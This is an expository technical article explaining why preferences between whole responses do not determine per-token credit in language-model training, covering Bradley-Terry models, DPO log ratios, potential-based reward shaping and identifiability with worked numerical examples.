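# Why preferences between whole responses do not determine the credit of each token

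## What does it mean to recover credit for single tokens?

Language models write text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. After training a model on ordinary text, developers often adjust it with preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or a model standing in for a person, judged better. Each judgment applies to the whole response. Credit assignment is the problem of using these judgments to give every token a number meant to represent its share in the quality of the response.

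*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. The model names nitrogen, then oxygen, and then writes "The third most is carbon dioxide." The third is actually argon. Suppose a rater rejects this response in favor of one that is identical except that it ends in "argon". Which token should be blamed for the rejection?

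Most readers would blame "carbon" for the mistake. Some would also blame "dioxide", although hardly anything else could have followed "carbon". One could also blame "third", since a response that stopped after oxygen would have been incomplete but not false. The rater may well have had a view on which token was at fault, but the preference label doesn't record it.

The usual training procedure, as Wu and colleagues describe it, does not work out each token's credit. A reward model, a second network trained to predict the raters' choices, gives one score to the finished response. The training algorithm then assigns that score to the last token and zero to all the others, though presumably nobody thinks the last token is responsible for the whole score.

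Researchers still treat the problem as open. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long text receives one final reward, it is still hard to tell which tokens were responsible. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) makes the related point that training updates at different token positions are not equally useful, even though the whole response shares one score. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the model's decisions, which it makes token by token, and the supervision, which is given only for full responses.

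### Writing as a sequence of choices

Let x be the prompt and y = y₁ y₂ … yₙ a response whose last token marks the end of the text. The prefix sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens generated before step t, so s₁ = x. At step t, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given sₜ. The sampling program then draws one token, yₜ, and appends it to sₜ to form sₜ₊₁.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the prefix.

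In most decision problems, the same state can be reached in more than one way, as when different orders of moves lead to the same chess position. A prefix has exactly one history because it contains every step that led to it. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a finished response at the end of each branch. Two responses share a path until the first token at which they differ, and then stay on separate branches even if all their later tokens are identical. This tree structure makes much of the mathematics of token credit simple.

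Per-token credit is a number r(sₜ, yₜ) that depends on the token and on the prefix before it. The word "dioxide" may have one value in the faulty answer about the atmosphere and quite another in a text about fizzy drinks. The total credit of a response is the sum:

R(x, y) = r(s₁, y₁) + r(s₂, y₂) + … + r(sₙ, yₙ)

### From total credit to a preference

Raters supply choices, so one needs an assumption that connects R to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt it reads:

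P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two totals are equal, each response wins half the time. If y's total is higher by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, the odds are four to one in its favor and it wins 80% of the comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

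Their paper is also an early large-scale use of the model with a sum inside it. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward for each moment so that the rewards summed over a clip predicted which clip people chose. Two simplifications in the fit carry over to text. A plain sum assumes the rater doesn't care when in the clip the good moments happen. Only differences between sums enter the formula, so people's choices don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues call this level "underdetermined" and shift the rewards to an average of zero.

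The summed model is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from short segments of behaviour, cites evidence that human raters also weigh the state in which a segment ends, which a sum over the segment misses. This objection is much weaker for text, because raters normally compare finished responses, which have no continuation to consider. Separately, Christiano and colleagues found that the logistic shape did not allow for enough rater error, so they mixed in a 10% chance of a random answer, since people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

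### What DPO fits

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call it a standard baseline. Its derivation starts from the older two-stage method, in which developers first fit R to the preferences and then train the model to produce responses with high R while staying close to the original model.

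Let q be the reference model, the model from which training starts. For a candidate model m, the quantity to maximise on a given prompt is the average, over responses y that m generates, of

R(x, y) − β log( m(y | x) / q(y | x) )

The second term is a penalty for departing from q, and the constant β (beta) sets how much it counts. The best candidate has a closed form:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

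It scales the reference model's probability for each response up or down according to total credit. The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It equals the average of exp(R(x, y) / β) over responses from the reference model and depends only on the prompt.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula for p and solving for R gives

R(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

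Substituting this into the quantity to maximise cancels q. The result is β log Z(x), which does not depend on m, minus β times the average of log( m(y | x) / p(y | x) ) over responses from m. That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when m equals p, so p is the best candidate.

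The second formula for R is the useful one, because it expresses total credit through the probabilities of two language models. The obstacle is Z(x), an average over every response the reference model could possibly write, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two totals. Both responses answer the same prompt, both totals contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Write L(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) for the log ratio of a whole response. Then the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(L(x, y) − L(x, y′)), and the DPO loss for a pair in which the rater preferred y is

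−log σ( L(x, y) − L(x, y′) )

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs by adjusting p.

The cancellation requires paired responses. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses single responses, each with a rating such as a thumbs-up. There is no second response to subtract, so the prompt's constant remains, and the method trains a separate function to estimate it.

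In the atmosphere example, let β be 1, and suppose that only the two responses exist and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Raters prefer the argon response in four comparisons out of five, so its total must be log 4 = 1.39 higher. Suppose the totals are 1.39 and 0. Then Z is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the best model gives the argon response probability 0.8 and the carbon dioxide response 0.2. The log ratios are log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92. They differ by 1.39, as the totals do, and adding log Z = 0.92 to each recovers the totals.

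Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that the log ratio of some model can represent any total credit R that fits the preferences, up to a constant for each prompt. Their result concerns whole responses in the ideal case. A trained model only approximates the best p.

### Splitting the log ratio token by token

Nothing so far has touched single tokens, since DPO in its original form treats a response as one indivisible object. But a language model does not store a probability for each complete response. It computes one for each next token, and the probability of the response is the product of these. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, for p and for q alike, and therefore also for their ratio:

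L(x, y) = ℓ(s₁, y₁) + ℓ(s₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(sₙ, yₙ), where ℓ(sₜ, yₜ) = β log( p(yₜ | sₜ) / q(yₜ | sₜ) )

The equality is exact. The log ratio of the response, which DPO uses as its stand-in for total credit, falls apart into one number per token without a remainder. In the small example the numbers come out like this:

| Token | Probability under q | Probability under p | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
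| each word up to and including "is" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "carbon" | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| "dioxide", after "carbon" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "argon", in the other response | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |

All the blame falls on "carbon", and none on the words before it or on "dioxide". Most readers would have assigned the blame the same way, which partly explains why people treat per-token log ratios as per-token credit. It also helps that the sum of the log ratios has the same form as the sum that defines R, and that the ratios take very little computation once one has the two models.

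Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gave this reading its theoretical basis in 2024, and it has since spread to other work. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that translate questions into database queries, writes out the same sum and treats its terms as token-level rewards that can be used for further training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) uses the size of each token's log ratio to weight the tokens in DPO, so that those with large values count for more. On one version of the Llama-3-8B model, this method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, from 40.8% with plain DPO to 50.6%, but lowered the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 8.2 to 6.9. These log ratios evidently contain information that a training algorithm can use, but that does not show that they measure what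 each token contributed.

People also look at per-token credit directly in a token heatmap, which colours each token of a response by its credit. To make one from a DPO model, one runs the finished text through the trained model and the reference model, subtracts the reference model's log probability for each token from the trained model's, multiplies by beta and colours the tokens accordingly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues published a heatmap in which a falsified salary stands out from the text around it. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a similar display for a preferred and a rejected response, and concludes from it that plain DPO gives imprecise token values.

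Such pictures tend to show a few dark words on a pale background, and there is some evidence that this pattern reflects how DPO changes a model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the average change in log probability for each vocabulary entry in a DPO-trained model, and finds that a small portion of the entries have very different probabilities than in the reference model. Viewers may take the dark words to be the ones the raters objected to.

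The sum behind it, however, follows from the rules of probability alone. It holds for any two language models, including a pair that nobody trained on preferences, so the fact that the terms add up correctly cannot show that they are the credit behind the raters' choices. Zhao and colleagues, who rely on the split, grant that it is not unique. The question is whether the preferences determine it. Someone who knew exactly how raters would choose between every two complete responses might have to put −0.92 on "carbon" and nothing on "dioxide", or might be able to move the blame to another word and still predict every choice equally well.

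## What do comparisons of whole responses determine about single tokens?

In the atmosphere example, we can move the −0.92 from "carbon" to "third" and raise "argon" from 0.47 to 1.39 without changing any predicted choice. The faulty response still totals −0.92. The correct response also contains "third", so its total is still −0.92 + 1.39 = 0.47. The Bradley-Terry model uses only these totals, so it still predicts that raters choose argon four times out of five. But "carbon" now looks harmless, "argon" looks excellent, and "third" looks like a bad mistake in both responses, including the correct one.

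Many other changes also preserve all the preferences. Every change that does so has the same form, which researchers in reinforcement learning call shaping.

### Moving credit along the text

A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each prefix. The numbers can be anything, except that Φ must be zero at every finished response. Shaping adds to each token's credit the potential after the token minus the potential before it:

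r′(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

In the example, Φ is −0.92 at the prefixes that end in "third", "most" and "is", and zero everywhere else. The potential falls by 0.92 at "third", so the credit of "third" falls by 0.92. The potential stays level at "most" and "is", so their credits don't change. It returns to zero at both "carbon" and "argon", so each gains 0.92 in credit.

Over a whole response, the changes add up to

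[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(sₙ)]

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only Φ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(s₁) remains. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) Here sₙ₊₁ is the finished response, where the potential is zero, and s₁ is the prompt. Therefore

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − Φ(x)

The change depends on the prompt but not on the response or its length, so it cancels in every Bradley-Terry comparison, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. Shaping therefore never changes a predicted preference.

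Φ must be zero at finished responses because otherwise one could add 1 to the credit of the last token in a single response, which would raise that response's total and its win rate.

### Why no other change fits

Conversely, if two credit functions r and r′ predict the same choices between all complete responses to a prompt, then r′ is a shaping of r.

The proof starts with the totals. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so one can invert it. If raters prefer y to y′ with probability P, then R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = log(P / (1 − P)). Pick any response y₀ and compare all the others with it. These comparisons give every total relative to R(x, y₀), but R(x, y₀) itself remains unknown. Two credit functions that predict the same choices therefore have totals that differ by a single number k:

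R′(x, y) − R(x, y) = k for every response y to the prompt x

For each prefix s of a response, D(s) is the sum of r′(sₜ, yₜ) − r(sₜ, yₜ) over the response tokens in s. It is zero at the prompt. Only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to s, so D(s) has only one value.

Let Φ(s) = D(s) − k. At a finished response, D is the difference between the two totals, k, so Φ is zero there, as a potential must be. From one prefix to the next, Φ changes by exactly r′(sₜ, yₜ) − r(sₜ, yₜ), which is the shaping formula. This completes the proof.

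The tree structure of text simplifies the step with the running sum. In chess, one would first have to show that the running sum is the same along any two routes to a position. It is, because the game can continue identically from there, and the totals must differ by k at the end either way. The tree also makes the ambiguity larger, because every prefix has its own potential, while two routes to the same chess position share one.

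For any single response of n tokens and any n numbers, say 5 for the first token, −40 for the second and 0 for the rest, some credit function assigns exactly these numbers to these tokens and still fits every preference. To construct it, let k be the sum of the chosen numbers minus R(x, y). Set the potential to −k on the prompt and use the shaping formula to compute each next value along the response. The potential reaches zero at the end, since −k plus the sum of the chosen numbers minus R(x, y) is zero, and it can be zero at all other prefixes. So if the only argument for the token values of one response is that they fit the preferences, there is no reason to believe them over any other values.

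### Four responses

A small example has four responses of two tokens each. The first token is A or B, and the second, which also ends the response, is C or D. Let R(AC) = log 3, about 1.10, and let the other three totals be zero. Raters then prefer AC to each other response in 75% of comparisons and have no preference among the other three.

The simplest split puts all the credit on C after A. Shaping this split with a potential of log 3 or −log 3 after A and zero elsewhere gives the other two columns of the table.

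| Token | Potential 0 after A | Potential log 3 after A | Potential −log 3 after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C after A | 1.10 | 0 | 2.20 |
| D after A | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of AC | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Total of AD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With potential zero, A is a neutral opening and C is the good move. With potential log 3, A is the good move, C adds nothing and D cancels A's benefit. With potential −log 3, A is a poor opening, D makes up for it and C more than makes up for it. All three accounts give AC a 3/4 probability of being preferred to AD, and they give the same probabilities as each other for every other pair, so more ratings of these four responses could not distinguish between the accounts.

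This example has six credits, one for A, one for B, and one each for C and D after each opening. The preferences determine only the differences between the four totals, which amount to three independent numbers. The other three numbers, the potentials at the prompt, after A and after B, remain free. In general, there is one free number for each unfinished prefix, including the prompt.

### When the choice of split changes the output

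This ambiguity matters for programs that use token values one at a time. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that steer a language model during generation without changing it. At each step, a reward model scores the text so far with each candidate token added, and the program raises or lowers the candidates' probabilities accordingly. One of these methods uses a reward model trained only on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model may give unfinished texts arbitrary scores, and call this an "unidentifiability problem".

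The paper's theorem is closely related to reward shaping. If a token's credit is the rise in score from one prefix to the next, then changing the scores of unfinished texts is the same as adding a potential. The paper's example puts the whole reward on the last token and zero on every other. A program that follows these values generates text exactly as the unguided model would until the last token, which is the only one it steers.

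In the example with four responses, different assignments of credit can make a model produce AC anywhere from 19% to 56% of the time. Suppose that the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and C and D likewise, and that β is 1. The best model in the sense of DPO then produces AC half of the time, since exp(R) is 3 for AC and 1 for each of the others. Suppose instead that a program multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential of its credit and rescales. With the credit on C, it picks A half of the time and then C three times out of four, so it produces AC in 37.5% of cases. With the credit on A it produces AC in 56% of cases, and with the penalty on A in 19%. All three assignments of credit fit the preferences perfectly, but none of them gives the correct 50%.

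Rashid and colleagues report that guiding a language model with a reward model trained only on complete responses did worse than fine-tuning the language model. Guidance did better when they also trained the reward model on partial responses, which fits their diagnosis. A real network's scores for unfinished text are presumably not random, since networks tend to give similar texts similar scores. But that tendency comes from the network and its training procedure, and preferences between whole responses do not correct it where it is wrong.

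### What the preferences identify

In statistics, data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every explanation that fits the data perfectly. Complete knowledge of the raters' choices identifies the difference in total credit between any two responses to the same prompt, and anything one can calculate from such differences. In the example, the best response that begins with A has 1.10 more credit than the best response that begins with B, whichever split one uses.

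A comparison between two responses that share a beginning gives no information about the credit of that beginning. AC and AD both start with A after the same prompt, so any credit function adds the same number r(x, A) to both totals, and it cancels in the difference. The comparison determines only the difference between the total credits of what follows the shared prefix. In the atmosphere example, the credits of "carbon", "dioxide" and the end marker add up to 1.39 less than those of "argon" and the end marker.

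Identical words after the split do not cancel in this way, because their prefixes differ. AC beats BC three times out of four. The reason may be that A is better than B, or that C is a better continuation of A than of B.

The preferences do not determine the sign of a token's credit. In the table, D after A is neutral, harmful or helpful depending on the potential. They also do not determine the difference in credit between two tokens that could follow the same prefix, unless both tokens end the response. A's credit equals B's in one column, is 1.10 higher in another and is 1.10 lower in the third. The difference between C and D after A is 1.10 in every column, but only because both tokens end the response. This exception is rare outside toy examples because the end marker is normally the only token that ends a response in ordinary text. It does not apply to "argon" and "carbon", because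 at least the end marker always follows them.

Having raters judge a response that stops right after A does not isolate A's credit, because the response has an end marker, whose credit after A is also unknown. The comparison identifies only the sum of the two credits, and shaping can move credit between them as before. Judgments of an unfinished fragment, rather than a short response, would be a different kind of data.

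The level of credit for a prompt is not identified either. Suppose a model gives a good answer to a hard question and a mediocre answer to an easy one. Preferences between answers to the same question cannot show which answer has more total credit, because Φ(x) can take any value for each prompt. If raters also compared responses to different prompts, and we assumed the Bradley-Terry model held for those choices, one such comparison with a known probability would fix the difference between the two prompts' levels of credit. The usual preference data contain no such comparisons.

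### Two assumptions about the raters

Even the differences between totals depend on the Bradley-Terry model being right. The value of log 3 in the example comes from the raters' mistakes, or at least their disagreement, since AC loses one comparison in four. If the raters always chose AC, any positive value of R(AC) would fit, and we would know only that AC is best.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this point in general terms in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Comparisons by raters who never err determine less about the rewards than noisy comparisons do, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the responses. Skalse and colleagues add that the result for noisy raters depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance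 that a rater answers at random. If AC still wins three times out of four under that assumption, the logistic part of the formula has to be 0.78 rather than 0.75, and the difference in totals becomes 1.25 instead of 1.10.

There may also be no total credits that fit the preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, u, v and w. Raters prefer u to v, v to w, and w to u, each time in two comparisons out of three. Each preference requires the preferred response's total to be higher by log 2, so the differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, but differences around a cycle always add up to zero. Such cycles can appear when developers pool the judgments of people who disagree, even if each person's own judgments are consistent. Training will still produce totals in that case,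 but they are a compromise, and splitting them among the tokens carries over their error in addition to the ambiguity from shaping.

### Shaping before language models

Shaping is much older than preference training for language models. In reinforcement learning, a learner often receives its reward only at the end of a long task, so designers add small rewards for progress along the way. This can go wrong if the learner can collect the extra rewards without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra rewards of the potential form never change which behavior is best. They also proved that no other form guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment, and they traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of other forms.

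Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that when later rewards count as much as early ones, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero, or else the learner could gain reward by going in circles. A response only gets longer, so text has no loops and this problem does not arise.

A change in rewards can also keep the best response the same while altering preferences. In the four-response example, lowering R(BD) from 0 to −5 leaves AC the best response, but raters would choose BD much less often. Shaping could not have this effect, because it changes all four totals by the same amount. Preferences therefore determine more about the credits than knowing the best response would.

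Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what data about whole trajectories determine about the rewards of single steps, for a general class of decision problems with finitely many states and actions. A complete trajectory is the counterpart of a complete response. They proved that knowing the exact total reward of every complete trajectory determines the rewards up to a shaping whose potential is zero at every starting state, but leaves the rewards of steps that no trajectory reaches undetermined. If an observer knows only the probabilities with which noisy raters prefer one complete trajectory to another, the potential can have any value at the starting states, as long as it is the same at all of them.

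The condition that the value be the same at all starting states does not apply to text. Skalse and colleagues let raters compare trajectories that begin in different states, so their proof can measure every trajectory against a single reference trajectory, leaving only that trajectory's total unknown. A language model's starting states are its prompts, and raters compare responses to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore needs its own reference response, which leaves one unknown constant per prompt.

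Their setting differs from text in two more ways. First, they assume a discount, a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Preference models for text normally have none, and the proof above does not need one because every response ends. Second, they allow the same action to lead to different states by chance. In such an environment, requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action excludes some shapings, because the potential after the step depends on which state comes next. As Skalse and colleagues note, this requirement excludes nothing when the state and action determine the next state. This is true of text, where the prefix and the next token determine the next prefix. Defining credit as a function of the prefix and the token therefore does not reduce the ambiguity.

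Whether this is a problem depends on how the credits are used. Skalse and colleagues argue that rewards often don't need to be identified uniquely, since all the candidates may lead to the same result in a given application. Training a model to the optimum is one such application. The best model depends only on the total credit of each response, up to a constant per prompt, so every shaping produces the same model. But shaping changes the credits of individual tokens, so the choice of shaping matters in applications that display or use those credits.

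### Inferring rewards from behavior

The same ambiguity appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced this problem in 2000 and acknowledged in the same paper that several reward functions can explain the same behavior. They described the ambiguity for agents that behave optimally and for rewards that depend only on the state.

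In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to agents that choose with some randomness and to rewards that depend on both the state and the action, a setting closer to that of a language model. They showed that watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. With text, it is hard to see what a second environment would be, since adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix.

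*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results on identifying rewards to infinite sets of states and actions. It also proves that if an agent trades reward against randomness optimally, the total reward along a trajectory equals a constant plus β times the sum of the log probabilities of the agent's actions. This is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, chance adds a term that is zero on average. DPO's formula for total credit has the same form, but subtracts the reference model's log probabilities.

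A perfectly trained language model therefore provides no more information about single tokens than the raters' choices do. The probabilities it gives to complete responses determine the total credits up to a constant for each prompt, as do the raters' choices. Any per-token numbers computed from such a model, including the log ratios of a model trained with DPO, are just one of the splits that fit those totals.

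## Does DPO's log ratio single out one set of token values?

Only one way of splitting total credit that fits a given set of preferences consists of the log ratios of a language model, so in that sense DPO does single out one set of token values. But that split depends on the reference model and β, which developers choose, as well as on the raters' preferences. All of this assumes that training has found the best model p exactly and that the preferences cover every response, though real preference data never cover them all.

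### From credit to log ratio

Take any credit function r that fits the preferences. Let the reference model finish a text many times from the same prefix s, and each time add up the credits of the tokens it writes after s. The soft value of s is a kind of average of these sums:

V(s) = β log( average of exp(remaining credit / β) )

The exponential gives good continuations extra weight, so V(s) is at least as high as the ordinary average. At a finished response no credit remains, so V is zero. At the prompt the remaining credit is the total credit, so V(x) is the β log Z(x) from the derivation of DPO.

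The best model's probability of writing a prefix s is the sum of its probabilities for all complete responses that begin with s. Each of these has probability q(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x), and its total credit is the credit G(s) of the response tokens in s plus the remaining credit. Adding them up gives

p(s | x) = q(s | x) · exp( (G(s) + V(s)) / β ) / Z(x)

To get the probability of the next token, divide this expression for sₜ₊₁ by the same expression for sₜ. Z(x) cancels, and G grows by exactly the credit of the new token. Therefore

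p(yₜ | sₜ) = q(yₜ | sₜ) · exp( (r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) / β )

and, after taking logarithms and multiplying by β,

ℓ(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive this equation another way, from the recursive formulas that reinforcement learning uses for the value of a state. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) independently derived the summed version in *DPO Meets PPO*. Their derivation includes an extra term for environments where chance affects the next state, but this term is zero for text.

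The right-hand side is r after shaping, with the soft value V as the potential. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage of an action. It is the value expected after choosing the token, r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁), minus the value expected before, V(sₜ). A token's log ratio is therefore its own credit plus the change it makes to the soft value of the rest of the text.

In the example with four responses, AC has a total of log 3 and the other three have zero. Let β be 1 and let the reference model choose evenly at each step. We start from the split that puts all the credit on C after A. After A, the remaining credit under the reference model is log 3 half of the time and zero otherwise, so V is log(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = log 2 = 0.693. After B, the remaining credit is always zero, so V is 0. At the prompt, V is log(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = log 1.5 = 0.405.

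| Token | Credit | Soft value after | Soft value before | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.405 | −0.405 |
| C after A | 1.099 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| D after A | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has no credit in this split, but its log ratio is positive because A makes C possible. The log ratios match the best model, which picks A two times out of three and then C three times out of four, since log(0.667 / 0.5) = 0.288 and log(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.405. A program that multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these values correctly produces AC exactly half of the time, which none of the three earlier splits achieved.

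The log ratio already accounts for the future, so a search does not need a separate value function to look ahead. Rafailov and colleagues show that the partial text with the highest credit and soft value, after the penalty for departing from q, is also the one with the highest probability under p. They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which they take as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned credit.

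### Equivalent credit functions have the same log ratios

Suppose we had started from a different split, r′, that differs from r by shaping with a potential Φ. From any prefix s, the remaining credit of every continuation changes by −Φ(s), just as the total credit changes by −Φ(x). So V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Substituting this into the formula for the log ratio gives

r′(sₜ, yₜ) + V′(sₜ₊₁) − V′(sₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

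Every Φ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues use this in their Theorem 1 to show that any credit function that fits the preferences has a corresponding log ratio that also fits them.

In the split of the four responses that gives A a credit of −1.10, C after A 2.20 and D after A 1.10, the soft value after A is log(0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.79, and the log ratio of A is −1.10 + 1.79 − 0.405 = 0.288, as before. So even if a rater thought of A as a mistake that C more than made up for, the log ratio of A would still be positive. Perfect preference data, together with q and β, determine the log ratios, but not which of the credit functions behind them, if any, the rater had in mind.

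### Why there is only one

After every unfinished prefix, a language model's probabilities for the next token add up to one. Since q · exp(ℓ / β) is p, log ratios satisfy

sum over next tokens a of q(a | s) · exp( ℓ(s, a) / β ) = 1

at every unfinished prefix s. Most splits don't. With all the credit on C, for example, the sum after A is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy this condition everywhere are the log ratios of some model, namely the one with next-token probabilities q · exp(ℓ / β).

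Now suppose that two splits fit the same preferences and both satisfy the condition. Let ℓ be one of them and p its model. The other must be a shaping of ℓ with some potential Φ. Writing sa for the prefix s followed by the token a, the condition for the second split becomes

exp( Φ(s) / β ) = sum over a of p(a | s) · exp( Φ(sa) / β )

So exp(Φ / β) at a prefix is the average of its values one token later. Consider a prefix so long that the next token must end the response. Φ is zero at finished responses, so the average is exp(0) = 1, and Φ is zero at this prefix too. One token earlier, every continuation leads either to a finished response or to such a prefix, so Φ is zero there as well. Repeating this step back to the prompt shows that Φ is zero everywhere, so the two splits are the same.

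This proof assumes a maximum response length, which any real system has. Without one, the result still holds among models that are certain to finish eventually. Their probabilities for complete responses could differ only by a common factor, and that factor must be one because each model's probabilities add up to one.

There are also as many equations as unknowns, because the preferences leave one free number for each unfinished prefix and the condition gives one equation for each. These prefixes include the prompt itself, where the equation sets the level that comparisons within a prompt could not determine. It gives every prompt the same baseline, so it provides no information about how answers to different prompts compare.

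The condition also limits the possible values. If the reference model picks the next token, that token's log ratio averages zero or less. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact average as minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. In the example, the average at the first step is 0.5 × 0.288 − 0.5 × 0.405 = −0.059.

Developers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, which makes these responses typical of q. Their average log ratio is zero at the start of DPO training, when p and q are the same, and must then fall. Rafailov and colleagues observed this on the Reddit summaries, where the log ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them widened. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average had little trend and the preferred responses stayed above zero. Raters may therefore have liked a response whose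 total log ratio is negative.

### The free constant in the logits

A network computes a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. Adding the same number to all the logits after a given prefix does not change the probabilities, so it does not change the log ratio either. Rafailov and colleagues identify the potential with this free number in a remark in *From r to Q*, which can make the log ratio seem ambiguous.

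They treat the logits as a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total future reward one can expect from each action. Here it includes the token's own credit, the term β log q for the token and the soft value that follows. They prove that, in a text tree, each credit function has exactly one Q-function and each Q-function exactly one credit function. So if we add a number c(s) to the Q-values at each unfinished prefix s, we change the implied credit function. Starting from Q-values equal to β log p, the credit of a token a becomes

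ℓ(s, a) + c(s) − c(sa)

with c equal to zero at finished responses. This is shaping again, with −c as the potential.

The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not control c. Token credit calculated from raw logits would therefore depend partly on accidents of training. The log ratio avoids this problem because the softmax removes c, so the remark about the free parameter applies to logits but not to log ratios.

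### What the running total measures

The sum of the log ratios up to some point in a response can serve as a score for the response so far. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these partial sums to grade mathematical solutions step by step. Models that do this normally need labels for every step, which are expensive. Yuan and colleagues train a model only on whether the final answer is correct, using the log ratio L as its score for a complete solution.

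Their Proposition 3.1 describes these partial sums:

ℓ(s₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(sₜ, yₜ) = β log( average of exp(L(x, y) / β) )

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model could complete the text after token t. In the example, the sum after A is 0.288. The reference model completes A to AC, with p/q = 2, or to AD, with p/q = 2/3. The average of these is 4/3, and its logarithm is 0.288.

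The proof takes one step. Since exp(L / β) is p(y | x) / q(y | x), averaging it over continuations drawn from q cancels the q of the continuation and leaves the sum of p over all continuations, which is one. The result is p/q for the text so far. Yuan and colleagues write this out as an induction from the last token backwards, also using only the fact that probabilities add up to one.

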